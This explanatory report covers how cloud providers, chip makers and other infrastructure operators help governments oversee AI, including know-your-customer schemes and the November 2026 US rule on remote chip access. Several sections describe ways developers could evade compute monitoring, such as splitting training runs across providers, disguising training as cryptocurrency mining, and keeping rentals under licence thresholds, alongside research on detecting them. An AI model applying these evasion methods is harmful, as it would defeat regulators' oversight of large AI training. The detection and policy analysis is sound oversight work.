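# How private infrastructure operators govern AI and internet safety alongside states

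## Who the operators are and how they come to govern

Private companies and non-profit bodies run most of the systems that AI and the internet depend on, including data centres, chips, domain names, internet addresses and app stores. These infrastructure operators are private bodies whose systems others must rely on to act online or to build and run AI. They can often see who is using a system and can cut a user off. Governments therefore ask, order or press them to help control risks such as fraud, cyberattacks and the misuse of AI. Some operators also make and enforce rules that no government asked for.

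ChatGPT, the chatbot made by the US company OpenAI, depends on several of these operators. OpenAI owns few of the chips it uses and rents computing mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a set of estimates from early 2026 by the research group Epoch AI. A user who opens ChatGPT in a browser goes to a domain name ending in .com. A registrar, a company that sells domain names to the public, entered that name in the .com registry, the authoritative list of names with that ending, which the US company Verisign keeps. The domain name system translates the name into an IP address, the number computers use to find one another. Five non-profit regional internet registries (RIRs) allocate and record those numbers, each for its own part of the world. A user who prefers an app usually installs it from Apple's or Google's store.

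| Layer | Who runs it | What the operator can see | What the operator can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Designers such as Nvidia, manufacturers such as TSMC | Direct buyers and the size of their orders | Sales and later support |
| Data centre | Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle | The account holder, the chips in use, hours of use, volume of traffic | The customer's computing |
| Domain name | Registrars and registries | The buyer's contact details (registrar); the name and the servers it points to (registry) | The name's link to the service |
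| IP address | RIRs | The organisation that holds each block of addresses | The registration, though the traffic itself passes through other companies' networks |
| App store | Apple and Google | The developer's identity and the app as submitted | New installations and updates |

Some of these powers are much stronger than others. A developer that loses its domain name can register another the same day, though its users then have to find it, whereas one that loses its data centre has no service until it finds comparable chips elsewhere. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, write that a data-centre operator sees little more than the number and type of chips, the times of use and the amount of internet traffic. The operator can still make a fair guess at whether a cluster of chips is training a model or serving the public without opening a customer's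 files. Serving the public requires constant data exchange with the internet, while a training cluster typically reads data stored on site.

### What counts as infrastructure

Not every large internet company is infrastructure in a strict sense. *Infrastructural Ordering* (Schramm, 2026) sets three tests. Other actors must depend on the company's system, often in several domains at once, such as war, trade and communication. Replacing the system must be costly or practically impossible. And its technical design, not only its announced rules, must constrain what those actors can do on a global scale. Much of Schramm's argument rests on design, because people can disobey or dispute a command but can't do either when their connection is simply cut off.

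In his example, a large online shop fails the tests as long as buyers and sellers have real alternatives. Even if they don't, depending on it for everyday shopping may be too mundane to count. But his list of infrastructures includes Amazon's data centres, along with satellite networks, the leading AI models and the big social media platforms, so the same company can plausibly pass the tests in one line of business and fail them in another.

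The tests also separate registrars from registries. A customer unhappy with a registrar can move a domain name to a competitor for a small fee. But only Verisign keeps the list for .com, and a .com name missing from that list doesn't work. The tests' results can differ between customers and change with events. Schramm takes from the scholars Susan Leigh Star and Karen Ruhleder the idea that infrastructure is a relation between a system and its users, so the same cloud service may be a convenience for one customer and indispensable to another.

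### Regulators, intermediaries and targets

An operator can control a system without being part of anyone's scheme of regulation. Theorists usually described regulation as involving two parties, a regulator who makes a rule and a target who has to follow it. In *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries*, Abbott and Levi-Faur (2017) centred their account on a third party, the regulatory intermediary, which stands between the two and helps make the rule work, for instance by monitoring targets or supplying expertise the regulator lacks.

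The regulator in this model does not have to be a state. The Marine Stewardship Council, a private body, writes rules for sustainable fishing, and auditors certify fisheries against them. *Exploring the formal and informal roles of regulatory intermediaries* (Brès, Mena and Salles-Djelic, 2019) cites research showing that these auditors learned so much from applying the rules that they came to influence what the council wrote. Intermediaries also have their own aims, and *Enriching the RIT framework* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal) stresses that it matters who selects them and how.

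*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to compute providers, the companies that rent out computing power. The government is the regulator, the provider is the intermediary, and the customer who trains or runs a model is the target. The provider would secure systems, keep records, verify what customers do and act against violations. The idea fits imperfectly in two ways. Amazon and Microsoft hold this position because they own the machines, not because a regulator selected them as it might select an auditor. Providers are also potential targets, since Google, Microsoft and Amazon all work on large models of their own, as Epoch AI notes. A duty to check customers would not cover that work, and it would give each company a closer view of its rivals.

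Operators come to govern by four routes, the simplest of which is legal duty. US export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, so chip makers have to pay attention to who is buying. Such duties can be short-lived. A US executive order of October 2023 began to introduce record-keeping requirements for compute providers, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

A contract can impose much the same duty as a statute. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the domain name system, requires registrars by contract to act on phishing and malware, and it can withdraw a registrar's accreditation for a breach. Voluntary agreements with a state are less binding. In July 2023 Amazon, Google, Microsoft and four other companies made commitments to the White House that included testing their AI systems for safety before release, but the agreement itself set no penalty for breaking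 them.

An operator may also act on its own, as SpaceX did in 2022 when its founder, Elon Musk, withheld its Starlink satellite internet service from Ukrainian forces near Crimea. The three-party model doesn't fit this case, because the same company makes the rule and enforces it.

In practice the routes overlap. Brès and colleagues place intermediaries on a scale from official, or openly endorsed by a recognised authority, to unofficial, or working outside the established channels. They also point out that an official intermediary may quietly change its mandate, and that the less a rule spells out, the more the people who apply it must interpret. A cloud company under a vague legal duty therefore decides a great deal for itself. A company may also "volunteer" because an official has hinted at something worse. This is informal pressure, a government's attempt to get an operator to act by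 persuasion or threat without a legal order, and outsiders can find it hard to distinguish from a free choice.

### Why computing power attracts regulators

Governments that want to influence AI have taken a particular interest in computing power, or compute. Heim and colleagues give four reasons:

- **Detectable.** Training an advanced model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which a developer can hardly buy or use unnoticed.
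- **Excludable.** Chips are physical goods, so a seller can withhold them. Keeping people away from data, algorithms or finished models is much harder.
- **Quantifiable.** Regulators can count chips and the operations they perform. The EU's AI Act sets extra requirements for models whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the US order of 2023 set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶.
- **Made by few firms.** At several steps of the supply chain a handful of companies dominate, and sometimes only one, so a government has few doors to knock on.

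A government can use these properties to see who is developing what, to steer computing towards some projects and away from others, or to enforce a rule by cutting off supply. These methods work best for very large models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of the compute behind models like GPT-4. A threshold low enough to cover a dangerous specialised model of that size would also cover many harmless ones.

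Better algorithms and chips also keep reducing the compute that any given ability requires. Heim and colleagues reply that the most capable models will still come from the few developers with the most compute, as long as adding compute keeps improving models. That seems right for the frontier, but it helps little with abilities that were at the frontier two years ago and now require little compute. Heim and colleagues also warn that close monitoring of compute could expose private data and concentrate power in governments or companies, and they would exempt small-scale AI computing and all computing unrelated to AI.

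### How concentrated the supply is, and where it sits

Far fewer companies operate near the start of the supply chain. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins describe Nvidia as the market leader in designing AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC as dominant in making them. The Dutch company ASML was the only producer of the photolithography machines needed to print the circuits of the most advanced chips onto silicon.

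Ownership of the finished chips has also become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It ranks Google first, mainly because of the chips Google designs itself. The estimates are based on company disclosures and analysts' reports, and the figures for China leave out smuggled chips.

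The wider market for cloud services, which includes much besides AI, is almost as top-heavy. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reports figures from the analysts Synergy Research Group for the third quarter of 2026, when businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure:

| Company | Share, Q3 2025 | Share, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 29% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% |
| Google | 13% | 16% |
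| Three together | 62% | 61% |

Google gained the market share that Amazon lost, and the three companies' combined share hardly changed in a market that grew by 55%. The rankings changed more lower down. SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI earlier in the year, entered the top ten with 3%, as did Anthropic, the developer of the model Claude, with 2%. Anthropic still rented most of its computing from Amazon and Google at the start of 2026, so a company can depend on suppliers at one layer and be a supplier itself at the next.

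Location matters separately from ownership, because a state can most easily enforce its law on machines inside its borders. In October 2023 Lehdonvirta and colleagues counted the cloud regions (clusters of data centres around a named place) of six large American and Chinese providers. They found 187 regions in 39 countries. Only 30 of those countries had regions with the graphics chips used for AI. China had 27 of these AI regions and the United States had 22, together almost as many as the rest of the world. But eight of the nine regions that offered the H100, then Nvidia's most powerful chip for training, were in the United States, and the ninth was in the Netherlands. Lehdonvirta and colleagues call countries without any public cloud AI computing "Compute Deserts".

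Their census is now three years old. It counted regions rather than chips and left out private clusters and Google's own chips, so it is a poor measure of capacity. More recent data on the largest sites suggest a wide American lead. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) draws on Epoch AI's list of more than 60 very large AI data centres that were operating or under construction in July 2026. Their capacity equals about 12 million H100 chips, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. China has three of them. A government without such sites has to work through foreign companies, foreign governments or its own market. Even when a government hosts them, the owner may answer to another state, because the big American companies commonly build abroad.

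### Public work, business or private power

People who agree on these facts still disagree about what the operators are doing. A cloud company takes the same technical step to close an account whether it is carrying out a legal order, dropping a customer who does not pay, or acting on its owner's opinion of the customer.

Heim and colleagues argue that compute providers should do delegated public work, with their obligations and mandate set by law. This is more a proposal than a description, and it covers the first of those closures much better than the last. Another view treats all three closures as ordinary business. A company chooses its customers within the limits of contract and property law, and a customer who objects can go elsewhere. Schramm considers this the law's default view and thinks it is mistaken, since it presupposes that customers can leave. A small firm probably can leave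 one of the big three clouds for another, at some cost, but a developer that needs hundreds of thousands of chips has far fewer places to go.

Schramm also sees the operators as businesses in outlook and organisation, rather than emerging states. But they exercise power with public effects, and he argues that existing forms of accountability suit them badly. Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, traces the problem to who built the technology. US government agencies and publicly funded universities designed the internet's basic protocols before businesses became involved, so the state kept some influence over how the network worked. Private firms, however, built the foundations of today's AI with their own money and for their own purposes, and industry produced nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024. Kim argues that governments have lost influence over AI and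 can no longer see where it is going.

The contrast may be too sharp. Schramm points out that public research money, procurement and licences helped create several of these private infrastructures. And if compute is as easy to detect and measure as its advocates believe, governments could regain some of the visibility that Kim says they have lost, although cloud companies hold most of the usage records they would need.

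## Cloud providers: checking customers, keeping records and cutting off service

Cloud companies already collect much of the information a government would need to oversee the training of large AI models, because they need it to bill their customers. Building on this, Heim and colleagues propose four regulatory roles for these companies: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer. Their proposal covers only the few customers who rent enough computing power for the most advanced models, and it would supplement the rules for AI developers.

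### The four roles

| Role | What goes in | What the provider does | What reaches the regulator | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securer | The customer's models, data and algorithms | Guards buildings, updates hardware, keeps customers' systems apart | Proof of meeting a security standard, if the law sets one | State-backed hackers, or the customer's own lapses |
| Record keeper | Identity details, chips rented, hours of use | Stores the records | Anonymous totals, or one customer's records on a legal request | False identity details, and use at other providers |
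| Verifier | The customer's declarations and the provider's measurements | Compares them | A report when they don't match | Disguised or divided work, and false alarms |
| Enforcer | A violation the provider has found, or an official order | Refuses, slows or ends service | A report of the violation and the response | The customer goes elsewhere, or the provider has no legal power to act |

Security is the role closest to what cloud providers already do. They supply guards, firewalls and firmware updates, while the customer is responsible for its own staff and software. Heim and colleagues think this arrangement protects a careful customer against opportunistic attackers but almost certainly not against state-backed hacking groups. They suggest stricter standards for any provider that can host the training of a leading model.

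Cloud providers can keep records without analyzing them. The records would help a government follow national trends in AI computing, and after an accident they could help investigators find out who ran the system. A customer can hardly hide how many chips it rented, but it can falsify a name, a billing address or an IP address, so those records are less reliable.

A provider acting as a verifier also has to check what customers declare. For example, a developer might declare that it is training several small models, which need no government approval, rather than one large model, which does. The provider would check whether the pattern of use fits that declaration and contact the regulator if it didn't. Heim and colleagues would accept spot checks for less risky work and reserve continuous monitoring for the riskiest.

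Providers can easily close an account, and Microsoft has withdrawn services from a military customer. But they can't currently stop one model while leaving a customer's other work running without looking at the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues also want to keep enforcement separate from verification. An order to cut off a customer may rest on intelligence that the provider has never seen, and some violations call for a fine rather than a shutdown.

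These measures depend on honest providers, but a company that trains its own models, or has invested heavily in a customer that does, has a reason to report falsely. Heim and colleagues would therefore apply the same duties to a provider's internal AI work. They also suggest inspections, protection for whistleblowers and possibly licences for providers.

### Customer checks, step by step

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, had already worked out the customer checks in some detail. They adapted the rules that banks follow against money laundering, and addressed their proposal to the US government:

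1. **Threshold.** The government sets a total number of operations above which the checks apply, and reviews it regularly. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount used to train models like GPT-4.
2. **Identity.** The customer supplies its name, proof of incorporation, registered address, directors and tax number. The provider compares these with government registries.
3. **Beneficial owners.** The customer names the people who control it or own at least 25% of it, with their dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers. This makes it harder to hide behind a shell company.
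4. **Purpose.** The customer explains in general terms what it wants the computing for, and whether it will rent any of it to others.
5. **Tracking.** The provider counts chip-hours (one chip in use for one hour) and converts them into operations. It sets warnings at fractions of the threshold, such as 50% and 80%.
6. **Cut-off.** A customer that reaches the threshold without completing the checks loses access.
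7. **Reporting.** The provider compares the customer with high-risk profiles that the government has defined, and reports any match. Warning signs might include a place on the US Entity List of restricted organisations, unexplained funding, or a request for far more computing than today's leading models need.

The provider would usually finish the checks before the customer used any chips, because orders of this size go through a sales team. Egan and Heim also expect few borderline cases, since most customers will stay far below the threshold and a few will go far above it. After approval, the provider would keep watching for changes, such as a customer that said it would serve a finished model but seems to be training a new one.

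Chip-hours are a crude measure, however. Developers run many experiments before the final training run, and Egan and Heim estimate that total use may be two to four times what that run needs. A customer could therefore cross the threshold without training any model that crosses it. This matters less when a provider has to identify the customer than it would if the provider had to stop the work.

### Counting chip-hours, and dividing them

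The 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for a training run. An Nvidia H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that rate, or 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a run at the threshold needs 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 70 million chip-hours. A developer with 30,000 chips would finish it in about 97 days.

If the developer divides the run evenly among three providers, each sees only a third of it:

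| | One provider | Each of three providers |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| Duration | 97 days | 97 days |
| Chip-hours | 70 million | 23 million |
| Share of the threshold | 100% | 33% |
| Warning at 50% | Day 49 | Never |
| Warning at 80% | Day 78 | Never |

Banks call this tactic structuring. US banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers split theirs into smaller ones, and Congress later made that a crime.

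Dividing a training run is harder than dividing a bank deposit, because the chips have to keep exchanging results. But *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) concludes that newer methods need much less communication, which makes it significantly more feasible to split a run across providers. It is less certain that developers will try. Providers could look for suspicious volumes of data passing between their sites, but a developer could probably mask the traffic, and no single provider would see the whole pattern.

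Seferis and Fist are more optimistic in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*. They propose a detection method that relies on realistic assumptions about what cloud providers can do, and report that it efficiently detects the forms of splitting they considered.

Heim and colleagues reply that providers should record the speed of computing as well as the total amount, because 10,000 chips working at once are conspicuous even if the total stays low. They also expect each new generation of models to need about ten times as much computing as the last. If the threshold were set just above today's models, a developer would then need more than ten large providers to stay under it everywhere, and there may not be that many. This second argument works well against a developer making a big jump, but much less well against one whose run only just reaches the threshold,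 as in the example.

Providers could compare customer lists to find shared customers, though US competition law may restrict what rivals can tell each other. Egan and Heim want the government to publish guidance on this, as it has for sharing information about cyberattacks. They also point to private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two companies identify their shared customers without revealing the rest.

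### What providers can tell without reading the content

A provider can make a first guess about a customer's work from billing data. A customer who rents tens of thousands of AI chips on a fast network probably intends to train a large model, and the length of the rental limits how large it can be. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and found that they often collect other data too, including power use and traffic between machines, to run the service efficiently.

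Software can make the guess automatically. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that reached 95% accuracy at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures. But researchers had mostly run those workloads themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, so real customers' workloads would probably be harder to classify. Even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent company to the government. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026), Ansari noted that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against customers who disguise their work.

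Three papers have since done so. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used routine chip readings such as temperature, power draw and memory use, which don't reveal the customer's data. They tried 20 families of disguise, including mixing training with ordinary use of a model and making training look like cryptocurrency mining. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on the power supply of a whole data centre.

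| Work | Source of the readings | Main result | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chips' own sensors | 98.2% accuracy overall | 43–87% accuracy |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | A probe on one chip's power cables | 97% accuracy | 48–88% of training detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | A simulated meter for a whole site | At least 96% of undisguised runs detected | At least 87% of runs detected over a day |

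Most disguises failed. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was right 92.2% of the time on average against disguises it had not seen before. It was least accurate against attackers who had studied an earlier version of it, and without them the average was 95.2%. Disguise also made training less efficient. The four methods that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28% to 69%. In small-scale experiments by Kimpson and colleagues, the one method that could evade their detector required 93–267% more computing to train an equally good model.

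These results are better than sceptics had reason to expect, but no one has yet repeated them on a working cluster of tens of thousands of chips. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips at a time. Their classifier also mistook about 3% of other work for training, which would produce many false alarms at a large provider. A match is therefore a better reason to question a customer than to cut off its service.

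Readings from the chips' own sensors work well for cloud providers monitoring customers, who don't normally control the machine that collects the data. The readings are much less trustworthy when the suspect owns the data centre and could forge them. An outside meter would avoid that problem and could help a regulator check the providers' own AI work, though Kimpson and colleagues warn that other jobs with a similar rhythm would also trigger it.

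All these methods can detect that a customer is training a model, but they don't show what data the customer used or what the model can do. Providers currently need to read the customer's files to verify either, though checks built into the hardware might eventually make that unnecessary.

### What became law

The United States went furthest towards making customer checks compulsory. In 2021 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Commerce Department to require cloud companies to verify who was opening accounts, as a defence against foreign hackers. Under President Biden's executive order of October 2023, cloud companies were also to report foreign customers who trained an AI model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

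Owners of very large clusters also had to report that the clusters existed and where they were. This duty began at 10²⁰ operations a second, well above the theoretical peak of the 30,000 chips in the example. The owner of those chips would not have had to report them as a cluster, even though they could complete a run at the training threshold in about three months.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out the customer checks. It would have required US providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, large or small, and to report large training runs. Heim and colleagues wanted checks only on the biggest AI customers. They note that critics thought the broader version would do little against hackers while harming privacy and US competitiveness. In September 2024 the department proposed a second rule, which would have required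 developers of the largest models and owners of the largest clusters to report to it every quarter.

Neither proposal had become a final rule when President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. The identity checks were also based on a 2021 order from his first term, so the revocation removed only part of their legal basis. A separate US rule of November 2026 covers renting AI chips from abroad.

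Other governments have concentrated on developers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the training thresholds of the EU, the United States and the UK, and lists only the EU's as in force. The EU's AI Act places its duties on a model's developer, not on the cloud company that rents out the chips. Larger data centres in the EU must report their energy use and data traffic, but for environmental reasons. The UK relies on voluntary agreements, under which its AI Security Institute tests models before release.

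Heim and colleagues point out that a 2017 Chinese law requires companies to assist state intelligence work when told to. This could give the government access to a cloud provider's customer records without any rule specific to AI.

### Privacy, cost and customers who leave

Privacy is the most common objection to customer checks. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), of Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, write in *Position* that such checks may be incompatible with some privacy regimes. They also question how far providers could monitor content and usage. Heim and colleagues argue, however, that the checks would cover a few large companies, while laws such as the EU's data protection regulation mainly protect individuals.

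That is only partly convincing, because the scheme would also collect the home addresses and birth dates of directors and owners. Sending them across borders could cause legal trouble, as the EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States. Foreign customers may also worry about where their business information ends up. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could report to the government of the customer's country, which would share some information with the US government.

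The cost of checking customers depends mostly on the computing threshold above which checks are required. Egan and Heim expected their scheme to affect only a handful of models at first, each costing tens of millions of dollars to train, so the paperwork would be a minor expense. Banking is a discouraging precedent, since US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion complying with financial-crime rules in 2022, but they check vastly more customers than a cloud company would under this scheme. As developers used more computing, more AI customers would exceed a fixed threshold, so the government would have to keep raising it or accept a larger and more expensive system.

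Weak enforcement would reduce both the burden and the benefit. US banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 and the number of reports rose sharply.

Egan and Heim accept that strict rules in one country could send business, including the riskiest business, to countries with looser ones. They and Heim's group favour international standards, possibly under a body like the one that coordinates rules against money laundering. The United States and its allies could then sell advanced chips only to countries that joined.

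In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) go further and propose denying computing above a threshold to any unverified user worldwide. But some governments may see light regulation as a way to attract data centres. Heim and colleagues also admit that restricting chip sales could damage the US chip industry and works only while the United States and its allies keep their lead in making chips.

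### Once a model is in use

Customer checks built around training miss much of the risk that arises after training. Ansari's *Beyond Training* argues that developers can now get more from a smaller model by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts at a problem. An ability that once required 10²⁶ operations of training might then require only 10²⁴. In the example above, that is 700,000 chip-hours, which the same 30,000 chips would complete in less than a day. Because this is only 1% of the threshold, it would not trigger a warning.

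Goemans and colleagues give a real case in which Qwen3-4B, a small model whose weights are public, performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Researchers achieved this with a new method of using more computing power when the model answers. Goemans and colleagues conclude that rules for training need support from other rules, including rules for the cloud services on which people run finished models.

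Open-weight models, which anyone can download, make the problem worse. Their users skip the expensive training stage, where customer checks work best, and those with their own hardware don't need a cloud provider. According to some of the work Ansari reviews, this makes control through cloud companies partly obsolete. That may be true for small models, but the largest open-weight models need more hardware than most people own, so many of their users will have to rent it.

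A provider could in principle extend its checks to customers who run models at scale. Heim and colleagues note that computing use gives some idea of how many copies of a model are running and how fast. They suggest a provider might require proof of government approval before a large launch. But few customers train models, and they rent chips for months, whereas finished models receive enormous numbers of small requests from people and programs. Ansari adds that monitoring individual requests intrudes on users' privacy far more than monitoring a training run does.

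Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models and found that 15 are based on technology already in commercial use. None was adequate against a well-resourced state that runs the model itself, and users can remove a model's built-in safeguards by retraining it.

The cloud company's customer is also usually the business that offers an AI service, rather than the person using it. Only that business knows who its users are and what they ask for. A tutoring service and a fraud operation of the same size could look much alike in their chip-hours and network traffic.

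## The US rule of November 2026 on renting AI chips from abroad

In November 2026 the United States made customer checks compulsory for data centres abroad that use advanced American AI chips. An operator must now check whether it is renting those chips to companies from China or another country under a US arms embargo, and it needs a licence to rent to such companies above a certain volume. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, released the rule on November 16, and it took effect three days later.

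### Renting what they couldn't buy

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries and use them over the internet. In an early example, the Chinese AI company iFlyTek gained access to Nvidia's A100 chips through cloud services and other go-betweens, according to *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, by the think tank CSIS.

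BIS's reading of the law left this gap open. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the bureau concluded in 2009 that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. Selling chips to a data centre in Malaysia therefore counted as an export, but the data centre could rent those chips to a firm in Beijing without the rental counting as one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies trying to get around the controls.

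Meanwhile, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote the controls on shipments several times. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, the 2022 version relied too heavily on the speed of the connections between chips, which manufacturers could understate. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced the measure of chips' computing power that is still used, and extended the controls to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries.

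The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, officially the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), would have gone much further. It sorted countries into three tiers for licensing and added controls on the weights, or trained parameters, of some advanced models. Amid protests from industry and US allies, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally removed most of it.

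### What needs a licence

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), aims to control chip rentals, mainly by requiring licences for chip shipments. Anyone exporting advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide a large amount of computing power to a covered company. The same applies to anyone who sells the chips on to another country or transfers them within one. BIS will judge applications case by case.

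The rule covers any customer whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. These embargoes apply to more than 20 countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The location of the data centre does not matter. A Beijing company's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese, but a German company's branch in Beijing does not.

Under US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. Officials can infer that awareness from a seller's deliberate avoidance of the facts, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking. Putting a reseller between the data centre and the Chinese customer doesn't protect it either, because indirect access also counts. US rules often disregard a small share of American parts in a foreign product, but that allowance doesn't apply here, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's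 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The duty can also arise after the sale. Suppose a data centre in Norway buys chips to serve local banks and later rents them to a large Chinese developer. The owner or operator would then need a licence, even if it took no part in the original purchase.

Operators that were already providing this much computing to covered companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Applying by then is not enough, so they depend on how quickly BIS processes applications. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions", which presumably means that the United States could stop their supply of chips. This is a serious threat to an operator that plans to expand, but less so to one that already has the chips it needs.

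The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. BIS says they don't pose the same threat to national security. But the exemption may be hard to enforce. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, for example, develops both video recommender systems and large AI models, and chip readings wouldn't show an operator which of the two a training run was for.

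### How many chips it takes

The licence duty begins above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the US measure of a chip's power. TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

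Morrison Foerster note that the threshold applies either to a single data centre or to "linked data centers" taken together. These are sites whose operators have networked them to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. Suppose a Chinese company rents 400 H100s at each of two sites:

| | First site | Second site | Both, if linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s rented | 400 | 400 | 800 |
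| Total TPP | 6.32 million | 6.32 million | 12.64 million |
| Share of the threshold | 53% | 53% | 105% |
| Above the threshold? | No | No | Yes |

The operator could try to stay below the threshold by separating the two sites' networks. That would make it harder for the customer to use all 800 chips for one job, though newer distributed training methods reduce the difficulty. A customer could also rent 400 chips from each of two unrelated companies, whose sites would probably not count as linked.

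The threshold, about 760 H100s, is low compared with earlier US policy. The cluster-reporting duty in the 2023 executive order began at roughly 100,000 H100s, more than a hundred times as many. Fewer than 760 chips would reach the new threshold if they were more powerful than H100s.

But TPP measures only the chips' speed, not how long the customer uses them. At 40% of their full speed, 700 H100s would perform about 9 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, close to the EU's training threshold of 10²⁵, yet the rental would stay below the US threshold. The rule is therefore better suited to slowing Chinese developers than to stopping them from training large models.

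### What sellers and operators now have to ask

BIS requires "robust due diligence" from chip exporters and data centres, including checks on any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries. The rest of what they need to ask follows from the tests for a licence:

| Question | Reason |
|---|---|
| Where are the headquarters of the customer and its ultimate parent? | These decide whether the rule covers the customer |
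| Who owns or controls the customer? | Other owners may reveal a hidden parent |
| Will it rent the computing power to anyone else? | Indirect access counts |
| How many chips do covered customers use, here and at linked sites? | The total may exceed 12,000,000 TPP |
| What does the customer use them for? | Recommender systems are exempt |
| Has any of this changed since the chips arrived? | A new use may need a licence |

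A chip exporter usually can't answer these questions alone. It sells to a server manufacturer or a data centre, and the data centre rents to customers whom the exporter never meets. So the exporter has to ask the data centre about its customers, and the data centre has to ask any reseller about the people behind the account. A false answer at the bottom of this chain can mislead every company above it.

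This work resembles the customer checks that Egan and Heim proposed, with two differences. In their proposal, providers would report suspicious customers and leave the decision to the government, whereas the new rule makes the operator decide whether a customer needs a licence and bear the risk of being wrong. Many operators are also foreign companies, so they are investigating their customers on behalf of another country's government.

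### Licences for five countries

The rule also requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them. BIS says these five countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that buyers there may pass the chips on to places where US law forbids them. A recent case involved Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

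Chips going to companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent don't need this licence as long as BIS receives the required reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore supply its Malaysian data centre without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor with only local customers has to apply for one. Washington can more easily punish an American company for a false report, but the exemption also gives American companies a commercial advantage.

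BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that it may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export-control system. It could also put individual companies on the Entity List. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences worldwide, whereas the new rule leaves most US allies alone. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the choice of these five countries is still open to question.

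### Whether earlier rentals were lawful

BIS presents the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls". Selling these chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary already required a licence. That requirement dates from November 2023, and the AI Diffusion Rule later moved it to a different part of the regulations. When BIS stopped enforcing that rule, many companies seem to have become confused about the requirement. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* explains that BIS issued guidance in May 2026 saying the requirement had remained in force. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Trump administration officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap.

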